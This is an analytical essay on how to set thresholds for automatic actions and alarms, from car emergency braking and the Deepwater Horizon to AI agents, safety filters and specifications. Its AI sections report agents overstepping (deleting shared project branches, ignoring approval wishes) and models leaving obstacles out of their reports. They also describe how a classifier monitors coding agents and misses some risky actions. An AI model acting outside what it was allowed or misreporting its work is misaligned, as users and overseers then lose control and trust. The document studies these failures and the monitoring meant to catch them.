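The Honda and Daimler figures come from *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) and *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025), in which NHTSA moved both investigations to a more detailed stage. One of the Daimler reports involved a death. Hyundai recalled its vehicles in May 2026 to update their camera software, according to NTD's *Hyundai Recalls 421,000 Cars in US Over Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026). The numbers of Hyundai reports and crashes come from Consumer Reports.

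The Tesla cases involved cruise control and the company's driver-assistance systems, not emergency braking. NHTSA closed its investigation on June 29, 2026, without requiring action, but said this was not a finding that no defect exists (*Unexpected Brake Activation*, 2026). Cars typically slowed by 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds, and drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the slowdown. After software updates in 2022, only three incidents had been reported so far in 2026.

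Tesla had the most reports by far and no known crashes, while 7% of the Daimler reports involved a crash. The chance that a false activation in a Daimler truck causes a crash is probably lower than 7%, because drivers may not bother to report mild ones. Daimler said that most of its false activations were brief and slowed the truck by only 5 mph. Still, the comparison shows why a count of false activations is a poor measure of harm, which also depends on how hard the vehicle brakes, the traffic behind it and the driver's ability to override the braking.

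In the Daimler investigation, some trucks of the same models and years had a different braking system, Wabco OnGuard, and drew significantly fewer claims. Frequent false braking is therefore avoidable in these trucks. But the claims don't include the crashes that each system failed to prevent, so they can't show whether OnGuard is better at recognizing obstacles or has a higher threshold.

Lost trust is also hard to see in complaint data. Many Honda owners said that dealers couldn't reproduce the braking or told them it was normal. Honda suggested that some customers might not understand the system's limits. An owner who hears that unexplained braking is normal has good reason to switch the system off, but NHTSA's totals don't show how many did.

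Trust has also come up in the debate over the federal rule that will require stronger automatic braking. In late November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the rule's deadline from September 2029 to September 2031 (NHTSA, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). The rule requires cars to respond to vehicles ahead at up to 90 mph and to pedestrians at up to 45 mph, and it includes tests for false activation. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology had progressed less than expected and that the extra time would make the systems "reliable, and trusted by American drivers" (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New*). Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary and dangerous.

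Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how many crashes the stronger systems would prevent in two years and how many false activations the extra time would remove. The complaints don't include either number.

### The Deepwater Horizon's inhibited alarm

Operators sometimes disable only part of a safety system. On the Deepwater Horizon, the crew had set some gas detectors to "inhibited" mode, in which the control panel would show detected gas but no general alarm would sound. Mike Williams, the rig's chief electronics technician, testified that he discovered this about a year before the 2010 explosion and complained repeatedly, the last time three days before the explosion (Los Angeles Times, *Safety systems were bypassed, rig worker says*, 2010). According to WBUR's *Worker* (2010), Williams believed that a fully working system would probably have sounded an alarm before the explosion.

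The rig's owner, Transocean, disputed this. It released statements from crew members who had heard alarms and part of an April inspection report that found no inhibited gas detectors, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Technician for Deepwater Horizon testifies that warning system disabled*. The maritime site gCaptain defended the general practice in its *USCG Deepwater Horizon Investigation Report REVIEW*. Welding shops produce smoke and showers produce steam, so it can make sense to keep a detector there from waking the whole rig while still sending its signal to the bridge.

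That defense is reasonable for a single troublesome detector, but weaker if nobody is responsible for acting on the alarms that reach the bridge. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) found that several gas alarms did reach the bridge during the blowout. The detectors did not shut down the engines automatically, and the bridge crew, who had no training or procedures for deciding when to do so, did not shut them down either. The Coast Guard concluded that an immediate shutdown might have prevented or delayed the explosions in the engine room area.

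The inhibited alarm was probably not the decisive failure, because the crew on the bridge had the information needed for a shutdown. Inhibiting it could still have left sleeping workers less time to escape. An automatic shutdown would have had its own false alarms, with serious consequences. The rig used engine power to hold its position over the well, so stopping the engines by mistake could have let it drift. A sensible compromise might have been to require several detectors to agree before an automatic shutdown, since one detector may pick up stray fumes, but gas at many points at once is much stronger evidence of a blowout.

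### Starting with an action that can be undone

A machine that can reverse its action can sometimes act while it checks whether a hazard is real. Uber's system could have braked moderately during the second it spent checking, then released the brakes if the hazard proved false. Braking at 3 meters per second squared for that second would have slowed the car by about 7 mph. The Tesla drivers complained about larger drops in speed, but NHTSA found no collisions. Moderate braking could be riskier in heavy traffic or on ice.

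Dividing an action into steps gives each step its own threshold. Suppose full braking does 1 unit of harm if it is unnecessary and prevents 20 if it is needed, while gentle braking does 0.1 and prevents 8. If full braking were the only option, it would be worthwhile when the probability that braking is needed exceeds about 5%. If the car can also brake gently, gentle braking is worthwhile above about 1.2%. Going from gentle to full braking adds 0.9 units of possible harm and 12 of possible benefit, so it is worthwhile above about 7%. The car therefore starts to slow earlier but brakes hard less often.

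This works only if the first step is easy to undo. A driver can press the accelerator to cancel unwanted braking, but a patient can't take back a shock, and a rig that has lost its position may need time to recover. For irreversible actions, $H$ includes all the harm that follows before anyone can correct the mistake, which is a reason to require stronger evidence unless waiting would lose most of the benefit.

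The threshold should be lower if people can override a false action, because that reduces $H$, and higher if they can step in after a missed event, because that reduces the benefit of acting automatically. A designer shouldn't assume that people are equally good at both. The Tesla drivers could feel the car slow and react, whereas the operator in Tempe had to notice that the car was *not* slowing. A button that cancels one action is also much safer than a permanent off switch. If automatic braking comes back on the next time the car starts, an annoyed driver who turns it off loses protection for one trip rather than for the life of the car.

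## AI assistants and agents that act, ask, warn or stay silent

Software that books meetings or edits code usually has time to ask the user before acting, unlike a car's emergency braking system. Being able to ask changes the best threshold for acting alone, and it makes unnecessary questions a new kind of false alarm.

### Two thresholds with a question between them

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz (1999) worked out when a program should ask. The example was LookOut, a Microsoft program that scanned the user's open email and estimated the probability $p$ that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut could then open the calendar and fill in an appointment, ask the user first, or do nothing.

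Horvitz assigns a utility, a number for how good the outcome is, to each of the three options, both when the user has the goal $G$ and when they don't. The expected utility of acting is

$$p\,u(\text{act},G)+(1-p)\,u(\text{act},\neg G),$$

and the formulas for asking and doing nothing have the same form. Each is a straight line in $p$, and the program should choose whichever line is highest. Doing nothing is best when $p$ is low and acting is best when it is high. Asking is usually best in between, because an unneeded question does less harm than an unwanted action.

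The two thresholds are the points where the lines cross. To simplify, suppose that a wanted action gains $B$ compared with doing nothing, an unwanted one does harm $H$, and a question costs $q$ and always gets a correct answer. On average, acting then gains $pB-(1-p)H$ and asking gains $pB-q$. The program should ask when

$$\frac{q}{B}<p<1-\frac{q}{H}.$$

The program should do nothing below this range and act above it. Like an automatic brake, a program that can't ask has a single threshold, $H/(H+B)$.

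Suppose that a wanted appointment saves the user 60 seconds and an unwanted one wastes 40. These numbers are invented, but they show how the range shrinks as questions become more costly:

| Cost of a question | Do nothing below | Act without asking above | Width of the asking range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 5% | 92.5% | 87.5 points |
| 6 seconds | 10% | 85% | 75 points |
| 12 seconds | 20% | 70% | 50 points |
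| 18 seconds | 30% | 55% | 25 points |
| 24 seconds | 40% | 40% | None |

The thresholds meet when $q = BH/(B+H)$. Beyond that point the program should never ask, and should act whenever $p$ is above 40%.

The time lost to an interruption also depends on what the user is doing. Someone concentrating hard might lose 80 seconds to an unwanted calendar window and 20 to a question, so the program should ask only when the probability that they want the calendar is between 33% and 75%. LookOut therefore tried to wait for a good moment. Horvitz found that people spent longer on long messages before opening the calendar, so the program waited longer before offering help with them. Better timing lowers $q$, which makes more questions worth asking.

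The threshold for acting without asking is extremely high when the action can't be undone. If an unwanted action would destroy eight hours of work, a six-second question is worthwhile unless the probability that the user wants the action is above 99.98%.

LookOut's probabilities shared a weakness with the Whakaari eruption model. LookOut was initially trained on 500 messages about scheduling and 500 others, but most people's email probably contains a far smaller share of meeting requests. If the true share were 1 in 20, a score of 90% that was calibrated for the training mixture would mean a real probability of only 32%, and the program would act when it should have asked. LookOut could keep learning from each user's own email, which might gradually correct this.

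### Needing help and wanting it

A person may need help but still turn down an offer of it. Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, estimate the two probabilities separately. If a false alarm costs $C_F$ and a missed chance to help costs $C_M$, their system should offer help when

$$p_{\text{accept}} \ge \frac{C_F}{C_F+p_{\text{need}}\,C_M}.$$

When someone is more likely to need help, the system offers it at a lower estimated probability that they will accept. When an estimate falls close to the threshold, the system uses extra computation for a second, slower check, which happened in about 11% of cases.

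They tested the system on 233 recorded sequences of activity in coding, writing and daily life. Its false alarm ratio was 23%, compared with 28% for the larger model that supplied its training examples and about 50% for an earlier agent trained for the same task. The system caught 99% of the opportunities to help and the earlier agent caught all of them, so the improvement came mostly from better discrimination and hardly at all from a higher threshold.

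No user received these offers. Three AI models voted on whether each person needed help and would accept it. Seven volunteers labeled 229 of the events, and their majority label matched the AI vote 89% of the time. When human judgments replaced the AI vote, the false alarm ratio was 26%, compared with 30% for the larger model.

It is also unclear which rule produced the results. An appendix gives a different threshold, $p_{\text{need}}C_M/(C_F+p_{\text{need}}C_M)$, and states that all the reported results used it. That formula makes the system *less* willing to help people who are more likely to need it. Here are both thresholds when a missed opportunity costs twice as much as a false alarm:

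| Chance that help is needed | Acceptance required by the main rule | Acceptance required by the appendix |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 83% | 17% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 36% | 64% |

The main rule follows from the stated penalties, and the appendix's version looks like an algebra mistake. The paper's tests suggest that the code may have used the correct rule, because the system offered help more readily when missed opportunities carried a higher penalty. Until someone resolves the contradiction, the results are decent evidence that the trained model is good at recognizing when help is useful, but weak evidence for this threshold.

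Calibration mattered too. With the untrained model's raw probabilities, the adaptive threshold did worse than a fixed threshold of 0.5. It caught 72% of opportunities, compared with 92% for the fixed threshold, and had a false alarm ratio of 32%, compared with 28%. A fixed threshold may therefore be better until the probabilities are well calibrated.

### How many questions are worth asking

Horvitz's rule applies to each question separately, but an agent working on a long task may ask many. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) limited the number of questions and measured what the agents lost. Eight language models handled 382 customer-service and shopping tasks. Other AI models played the customers, who revealed their preferences only when asked.

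Each question cost between one and three units of attention. The first unit was for the interruption itself, and an AI judge added up to one unit if the question was hard to read and another if it wasn't worth asking. The average results, with task scores out of 100, were:

| Questions allowed | Reduction in attention cost | Task score | Share of the gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | About 35 | 0% |
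| 1 | 73% | 42.3 | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 45.4 | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 46.6 | 80% |
| Unlimited | – | 49.4 | 100% |

Zhang and colleagues emphasize that agents with small question budgets kept 86% to 94% of the total score. The last column is more informative, because agents that never asked anything already scored about 35. Agents limited to one question lost half of the improvement that asking could achieve.

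Still, questions after the third added only about 1.8 points per unit of attention, roughly half the average. A user who would give up more than about two points to save a unit of attention would be better off with a limit on questions. Telling the models to ask sparingly reduced the attention required by only 16%.

The best limit on questions depends heavily on the model. In the telecom tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions on average and gained 5.5 points from them, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. The researchers used an illustrative exchange rate of three points per unit of attention. At that rate, the three models that asked most efficiently did best with two or three questions, and the other five did best with one. A single limit for every assistant would therefore restrict useful questions as well as useless ones.

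A limit on questions also doesn't help when an agent fails to ask something it should. Each shopping task left out about seven requirements, and even agents that could ask unlimited questions learned only 31% of them. For those agents, missed questions were a bigger problem than unnecessary ones.

The researchers also gave agents a memory of the user's earlier answers and had them review each question before asking it. This reduced the demand on the user's attention by a further 13%, with little loss in score. The same review without the memory made the questions worse.

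Simulated customers don't get tired or annoyed, so the study can't show how people would react to the extra questions. Two annotators compared 120 pairs of conversations. When both conversations had the same number of questions, the annotators rated the one with the higher attention cost as more tiring in 75% of the cases where they had a preference. This supports the measure, but reading a conversation is much easier than taking part in one. The results also depended on how the simulated customers behaved. With GPT-6 Astra and a limit of one question, adding the memory-based review raised the score by 11.7 points when customers revealed only what the agent asked for, but lowered it by 2.5 points when they followed their original instructions.

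### Trust after an agent oversteps or holds back

An agent can lose trust even if its work is correct. Oh, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, had 30 students and professionals read week-long records of an agent at work and rate how much they would trust it. In one record, the user of a language-learning app wants to approve every calendar entry. The agent asks on day 2, but on day 4 it adds a review session without asking. The session is fine and conflicts with nothing.

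On a five-point scale, average trust fell by 1.86 points when an agent that had been following the user's wishes ignored them, and by another 0.44 points when it ignored them a second time in a row. It rose by 1.27 points when the agent went back to following them. In records where the agent followed the user's wishes, ignored them once and then followed them again, trust started at 4.43 and ended at 3.43, even though participants rated the agent's last action as highly appropriate, at 4.71.

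Trust also fell when agents asked too often. One participant stopped trusting an agent "after it asked the user again twice" despite instructions not to. But acting without permission bothered people more. When the user wanted to approve actions, participants in 68% of comparisons preferred an agent that asked first but left something out over one that finished everything without asking. When the user had delegated the task, only 15% preferred an agent that acted directly but left something out over one that finished everything but asked unnecessarily.

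These results support a higher threshold for acting alone than for asking, but they don't measure an ordinary cry-wolf effect. Ignoring an explicit instruction is worse than guessing wrong, and people may forgive honest mistakes more easily. The participants also only imagined being the user, so none of them had to deal with an unwanted appointment or sit through repeated questions.

The same researchers tested nine models with simulated users and found that the agents often held back too much. In tasks where the user wanted the agent to go ahead, 77% of attempts ended without the agent properly trying to act. The figure was 46% for Claude Opus 5, the best model in the test.

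Opus 5 matched the user's preferred level of independence only 52% of the time. AI judges still gave it an average trust score of 4.25 out of 5, because their scores depended more on the quality of the work than on this match. Human readers penalized such mismatches heavily, so there is good reason to doubt estimates of lost trust that come only from AI judges.

Timing also made a large difference. Participants accepted correct help that competed with their current work only 27% of the time, but 98% accepted help prepared overnight, even if it needed corrections in the morning. An agent that isn't sure whether to interrupt can often do the work and show it later, as long as the work is easy to discard.

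### A robot that asks for help

*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) has the strongest design of the four recent studies of agents and robots. Twenty people supervised a real four-legged Spot robot as it explored an outdoor area. They also had to check the objects it detected, so answering its requests for help took attention away from other work.

Each person did three ten-minute sessions in random order. One had no alerts. In another, the robot asked for help if it had barely moved for 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10. In the remaining session, a learned policy made the robot ask for help if it seemed unlikely to progress alone and a person seemed likely to be useful. The researchers had trained this policy in simulation and compared it with other policies using simulated operators who responded instantly.

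| | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (square meters) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to useful help | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score (lower is easier) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust score | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

The learned policy improved exploration and reduced workload, and both differences were statistically significant. Multiplying the averages suggests that it eliminated about five useless alerts per session, along with one or two useful ones. But trust did not differ significantly between the three conditions ($p = 0.33$), and average trust was slightly higher with the fixed rule.

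Jiang and colleagues suggest that people found the fixed rule easy to understand because it responded to obvious signs, such as a robot standing still. With only twenty people and ten minutes, the study was also too small and short to rule out a modest change in trust. Even so, fewer unnecessary alerts left people more time for other work. A designer can count that immediate benefit without assuming any cry-wolf effect.

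The four studies rely on real people to very different degrees:

| Study | Main test | What real people did |
|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | Recorded activity with AI judges | Seven volunteers labeled 229 events |
| Zhang and colleagues | Simulated customers | Two annotators compared 120 pairs of conversations |
| Oh and colleagues | Simulated users | Thirty people rated written scenarios |
| Jiang and colleagues | Simulated operators, then a physical robot | Twenty people supervised the robot |

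### Permission prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked for permission before running most commands or changing files. Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93% and described "approval fatigue," in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

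A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 97% of commands are harmless, a careful user should approve about 97% of them. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they are willing to reject things. But a plan can be unsuitable in many more ways than a routine command, and people may reject one to ask for changes.

Much better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work without telling them what the study was measuring. At some point in each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

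The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than people working on their own projects. Those who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked quickly all along, which would exaggerate the decline. But 17% is already very low for a safeguard that depends on people reading the prompt.

Horvitz's calculation assumes that a question gets a correct answer. If users catch only a fraction $v$ of harmful commands, a prompt is worth its cost when

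$$d > \frac{q}{vH},$$

where $d$ is the chance that the command is harmful. Suppose a prompt takes five seconds and a harmful command would waste ten hours. With perfect attention, the agent should ask if the chance of harm is above 1 in 7,200. If users catch 13.6% of harmful commands, the threshold rises to about 1 in 980, and if they catch 5% it rises to 1 in 360.

Prompting too often therefore makes the important prompts less effective. Suppose people catch 5% of the harmful commands they are asked about when the assistant asks about every command, and 17% when it asks rarely. Asking rarely would then stop more harmful commands as long as the prompts covered more than about 30% of them. Sirens involve the same tradeoff, except that people ignore a siren by staying where they are and ignore a permission prompt by clicking "approve."

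Many users had already opted out of the prompts, so adding more would not have protected them. Anthropic reports that 62% had used the mode that bypasses permissions or had turned off prompts for commands in the Bash shell, which can run almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the bypass mode.

Anthropic has largely replaced the prompts with "auto mode," in which a classifier reviews risky actions. The classifier screens them quickly, then does a more careful check of any it flags. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several consumer and team plans in August 2026. In the experiment, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw.

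Adding the testers' decisions to the classifier's would have helped very little, because the testers caught only six (5%) of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier let through. They caught 15% of those it blocked. The two checks evidently tended to miss the same commands, although people might do better if they saw only a few difficult cases.

The classifier did less well on subtler problems. Anthropic's earlier post describes a test on 52 real actions in which Claude went beyond what the user wanted, such as deleting shared branches of a project after a vague request to clean up old ones. The classifier missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

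On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees' agents, the classifier's false positive rate was 0.4%. Even at that rate, most of the actions it blocks can be harmless. If 1 action in 1,000 were harmful, it would block about 83 harmful actions and 400 harmless ones out of every 100,000. But most of these false alarms never reach a person. The agent gets a refusal and looks for a safer method, and the user gets involved after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. Users see fewer questions, and the ones they see are more likely to involve a real problem.

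Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The classifier may not explain the whole difference, because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm. Anthropic is also evaluating its own product. It still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when Claude makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

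### Problems that agents don't report

An agent can also fail by leaving out something the user needs to know. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that in two tests its new models more often failed to mention obstacles. For example, an agent's report might not mention that a missing file blocked part of the work. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

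This is a missed event, so it mainly damages reliance. Users who find a few omissions may start checking everything, which removes much of the benefit of delegating.

The threshold for mentioning a problem in the final report should usually be far lower than the threshold for interrupting the user. The user will read the report anyway, so one more sentence might take only five seconds. If it could save an hour of confusion, it is worth including when there is more than a 1 in 720 chance that it matters. But an agent that reported every trivial doubt would make the important ones hard to find. Putting the obstacles that changed the result first, and the minor ones in a separate list, would let users skip the minor ones without missing the rest.

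### Safety filters and reports to the police

AI companies also use filters to stop people from getting dangerous help, and these filters sometimes catch harmless requests. A system can refuse flagged requests, but Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) describes safeguards that sent some of them to a weaker model instead.

As with gentle and full braking, the milder response can have a lower threshold. Suppose refusing an innocent request does 1 unit of harm and refusing a dangerous one prevents 100. If refusal is the only safeguard, the system should refuse when the probability of danger is above about 1%. If answering with a weaker model does only 0.2 units of harm to an innocent user and prevents 80 units when the request is dangerous, the system should switch to that model above about 0.25% and refuse only above about 4%. Most people who trigger the filter by mistake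 then still get an answer.

The service should tell users about the switch, though. Otherwise, they may conclude that the better model is bad at their subject, and they would have no reason to appeal or rephrase the question. The company would also receive fewer complaints about false alarms, which would make the filter look more accurate than it is.

Reporting a user to the police is much harder to reverse, and real threats are extremely rare. Suppose a service has 100 million users, ten of whom are planning an attack and reveal it in their conversations. A filter that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 other users would flag nine attackers and about 10,000 innocent people. If human reviewers then recognized 90% of the real cases and wrongly passed on 1% of the rest, the police would receive about eight correct reports and 100 false ones.

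A 7% chance of preventing a killing could easily justify a careful police inquiry, but not treating the person as an armed attacker, as officers did with Taki Allen in Baltimore County. The threshold for making a report depends on how the police will respond, so the company should tell them how uncertain the report is and what evidence supports it.

Reporting users only when an attack is *imminent* would reduce the number of false reports, but it would also exclude someone who is planning an attack months ahead. Closing the account instead of reporting the user can leave the danger in place while ending the company's ability to monitor it. If users come to expect frequent reports, some who need help may stop discussing violent thoughts or move to a service that doesn't check. The filter would then miss people it could previously have found, and the company's own records wouldn't show that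 it had missed them.

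## How to write the tradeoff into a specification

Uber's one-second delay in Tempe was a judgment about how bad false braking is compared with a collision, but Uber expressed it as a length of time. A specification, the document that defines what a system must do, can make this kind of judgment explicit. It can assign a penalty to each type of error; cap the false positive rate and require as much detection as possible under that cap; or limit the number of false alarms per hour, task or user.

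### Stating the costs

Fahrenkrog-Petersen, Tax and colleagues (2019), in *Fire Now, Fire Later*, wrote a cost model for software that monitors business processes, such as loan applications, and raises an alarm when a case seems likely to end badly. Stepping in costs $C$ and prevents a fraction $e$ of the loss $L$. Their model also includes an extra cost, here called $A$, for stepping in when nothing was wrong:

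| | Case would end badly | Case would end well |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | $C+(1-e)L$ | $C+A$ |
| No alarm | $L$ | 0 |

Comparing the rows gives the earlier threshold for lost trust, with $A$ in place of $kV$ and an allowance for partial protection:

$$p > \frac{C+A}{eL+A}.$$

One of their examples is a bank that blocks a credit card when it suspects fraud. $C$ is the cost of sending a new card, and $A$ is the chance that a wrongly blocked customer leaves, multiplied by the customer's assets. Suppose a new card costs $10, the fraud would cost $500 and blocking prevents 80% of that loss. If no customers left, the bank should block the card when the chance of fraud is above 2.5%. If 2% of wrongly blocked customers leave and each has $20,000 in the bank, $A$ is $400 and the threshold rises to 51%.

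That second figure is probably far too high, because a bank that loses a $20,000 deposit loses only the future profit from that customer's business. If that profit is $2,000, $A$ is $40 and the threshold is 11%. Also, some of the customers who left would have left anyway. Writing the costs down lets other people find mistakes like these, which they couldn't do if the specification gave only the 51% threshold.

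Fahrenkrog-Petersen and colleagues chose the threshold by trying different values on past cases and keeping the one with the lowest total cost. A specification can fix the costs and this procedure, and let the score threshold change whenever the software does. They also tested delaying the alarm until the score had stayed above the threshold for several steps in a row, which lowered net costs on records of real processes, including loan applications and traffic fines.

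With calibrated probabilities, this form of specification needs no separate base rate, because the probability threshold depends only on the costs.

### Capping the false positive rate

Capping the false positive rate avoids having to agree on the costs of errors. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that, under such a cap, a system detects the most real events if it acts whenever the likelihood ratio exceeds a fixed number $\gamma$, chosen so that the system just meets the cap. An engineer can set $\gamma$ using harmless cases alone, without knowing how common the event is or how much damage it does.

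However, the cap implies a cost ratio anyway. Acting above a likelihood ratio of $\gamma$ is the right policy only for someone who considers one missed event as bad as

$$\frac{1-\pi}{\pi\gamma}$$

false alarms, where $\pi$ is the base rate. Here are the results for the detector from the earlier examples, which catches 95% of events with a false positive rate of 5%:

| Cap on false positive rate | Events caught | False alarms equal to one miss, if 1 case in 1,000 is an event | The same, if 1 case in 100 is an event |
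|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 999 | 99 |
| 1% | 83% | 106 | 11 |
| 0.1% | 58% | 9 | 0.9 |

A manager who picks a 1% cap on false alarms because it sounds strict has implicitly decided that a miss is 106 times as bad as a false alarm, or 11 times as bad at the higher base rate. At that higher rate, a 0.1% cap implies that a false alarm is slightly worse than a miss, a tradeoff hardly anyone would choose for a serious hazard.

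Maximizing detection under a cap also uses the whole false-alarm allowance, however good the detector is. Suppose 100 of 100,000 cases are events and a supplier improves $d'$ from 3.3 to 5. Under a 1% cap, the new detector catches 99.6% of events but still gives 999 false alarms. If each action costs $1 and each unprevented event costs $10, the total cost is about $1,100, more than the $1,000 cost of never acting. Setting the threshold from these costs would catch 94% of events with 29 false alarms, for about $180.

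A cap is still useful if people can't agree on the costs, or if a false alarm does harm that people are unwilling to trade for money. The specification should then give the implied cost ratio next to the cap, so readers can judge whether they accept that ratio.

### Budgeting alarms

An alarm budget is set per hour or per shift because that is how people experience alarms. Under the guidance for ISA-18.2, the International Society of Automation's standard for alarms in process plants, an average of about six alarms an hour per operator is very likely to be acceptable, and about 12 is the most an operator can manage. Fewer than 1% of ten-minute periods should have more than ten alarms. The children's hospital in Bonafide's video study had about 21 alarms an hour, though nurses and plant operators do different work.

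To turn an alarm budget into a threshold, a designer needs to know how many checks the system makes. If a plant's software checks 1,000 measurements every minute, a budget of six alarms an hour allows one alarm per 10,000 checks. If the number of measurements doubles, the allowed alarm rate per check halves. A cost-based threshold would stay the same and produce twice as many alarms.

The plant guidance counts all alarms, true and false. This works as a limit on workload, since true alarms also take time, but it works badly as a limit on errors, because a plant could meet it by removing useful alarms. It is also hardest to meet in an emergency, when many things really are wrong. The separate limit on ten-minute periods matters because 144 alarms in one hour and none for the rest of the day would still average six an hour.

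An alarm budget implies a tradeoff between false alarms and missed cases that changes from day to day. If a reviewer can check 20 cases a day, the twentieth might have a 1% chance of being serious on a quiet day and 30% on a bad one. This is reasonable if the reviewer's time is the limit, because checking one more case means skipping another. It is much harder to justify if the alarms go to a machine that could handle more.

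The three forms respond differently when conditions change:

| Form | If events become ten times as common | If the number of checks doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Stated costs | Same probability threshold, more alarms | Same probability threshold, twice the alarms |
| Cap on false positive rate | Same score threshold, but a miss counts for a tenth as much | Same score threshold, twice the false alarms |
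| Budget for all alarms | Higher threshold, because true alarms use up the budget | Higher threshold |

### Five percent of what?

A false positive rate of 5% means little until the specification names the unit. If a task involves ten independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1-(1-0.05)^{10} \approx 40\%.$$

Keeping the rate for the whole task at 5% would require about 0.5% per check. But successive checks are often similar, so with a rate of 5% per check, the rate for the task can be anywhere between 5% and 40% and has to be measured.

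Xu and Sankar (2026), in *Evidence of Absence*, give a striking example. They used 56 microphones on a car's roof to listen for vehicles approaching a blind junction from behind a building. They capped the share of hazard-free time windows in which the system would warn the driver, then counted the resulting alarms:

| Cap per time window | False alarms per hour | False alarms actually counted |
|---|---|---|
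| 1% | 58 | 6 |
| 2% | 107 | 11 |
| 5% | 262 | 27 |

Even a 2% cap allowed almost two false alarms a minute. The software made a decision every tenth of a second, or 36,000 an hour, and 2% of that is 720, or 12 a minute. Neighboring windows tended to trigger together, so there were fewer separate alarms.

The hourly figures are also very uncertain. Xu and Sankar had only about six minutes of hazard-free sound, so each false alarm added 9.7 to the hourly rate, and the 95% interval for the 2% cap runs from 19 to 214 false alarms an hour. The figures also describe time spent listening at junctions, not ordinary driving. A driver who waits at blind junctions for 50 seconds of each hour would get about 1.5 false alarms an hour at that rate, if the system stayed silent elsewhere.

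In recordings from a stationary car, the system detected 88% of hidden vehicles at the 2% cap, on average 1.7 seconds before they came into view. When the car was moving, detection under the same cap fell to 29%. A specification that states the cap without the conditions would therefore miss the system's biggest weakness.

The difference between units was smaller in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026), which modeled when drivers take over from a driver-assistance system while closing in on the vehicle ahead. The model estimated the chance of a takeover every quarter of a second, for up to three seconds. An alarm counted as false if the driver didn't take over during that episode.

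One threshold was set to give a 5% false positive rate per quarter-second interval. On drivers the model hadn't seen, the rate was 5.3% per interval but 10.0% per episode. Episodes lasted nine intervals on average, so independent errors would have produced a rate of nearly 40% per episode. The errors were evidently far from independent, and assuming independence would have badly overstated the per-episode rate.

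A different threshold, set for a 5% false positive rate per episode, gave 5.3% and detected 48% of takeovers instead of 57%. Two suppliers could therefore both report a false positive rate of 5.3% while using different thresholds and detecting different shares of takeovers.

Wang and Zhou point out that neither rate measures false alarms per hour of driving, because they selected episodes for comparison rather than recording continuous driving. If an hour of driving included 20 such episodes in which the driver didn't take over, a 10% rate would mean two false alarms.

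The specification needs to define a hit with the same care. With the threshold for 5% per episode, the model raised an alarm before 48% of takeovers but gave at least one second's notice for only 29%. Counting any alarm before the event as a hit would include warnings that come too late to use.

### The American braking rule

The federal rule on automatic braking, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, uses two track tests to limit false activations. In one, a car drives at 80 km/h toward a steel plate like those used to cover holes during roadwork. In the other, it drives at the same speed between two parked cars whose nearest front wheels are 4.5 meters apart. In both tests, the automatic brakes must add less than 0.25 *g* to the deceleration from the driver's own braking. An extra 0.25 *g* for one second would slow a car by about 9 km/h.

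The rule doesn't limit false braking per mile or per hour. It doesn't limit false warnings at all, so a car could sound its collision alarm at every steel plate and still pass. The tests also exclude rain, fog, a low sun ahead and overhead structures such as bridges and signs, which are some of the situations most likely to confuse a camera or radar.

The requirements for detection are much broader. The car must avoid touching another vehicle or a pedestrian dummy in tests that cover many speeds, distances and, for pedestrians, light levels. A manufacturer that cared only about passing would have a strong reason to make the car brake readily everywhere except around steel plates and parked cars. Real manufacturers also worry about complaints, recalls and lawsuits, but the rule mostly leaves it to them to limit false braking.

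No manufacturer has to comply before September 2029, and the proposed delay to 2031 is not final. Harris, Cheatum and Brown wrote in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (April 2026) that litigation and a freeze by the Trump administration had left automakers unsure whether, when and in what form the rule would take effect. NHTSA is now asking for data on false braking and its risks, and that data could support a limit based on distance.

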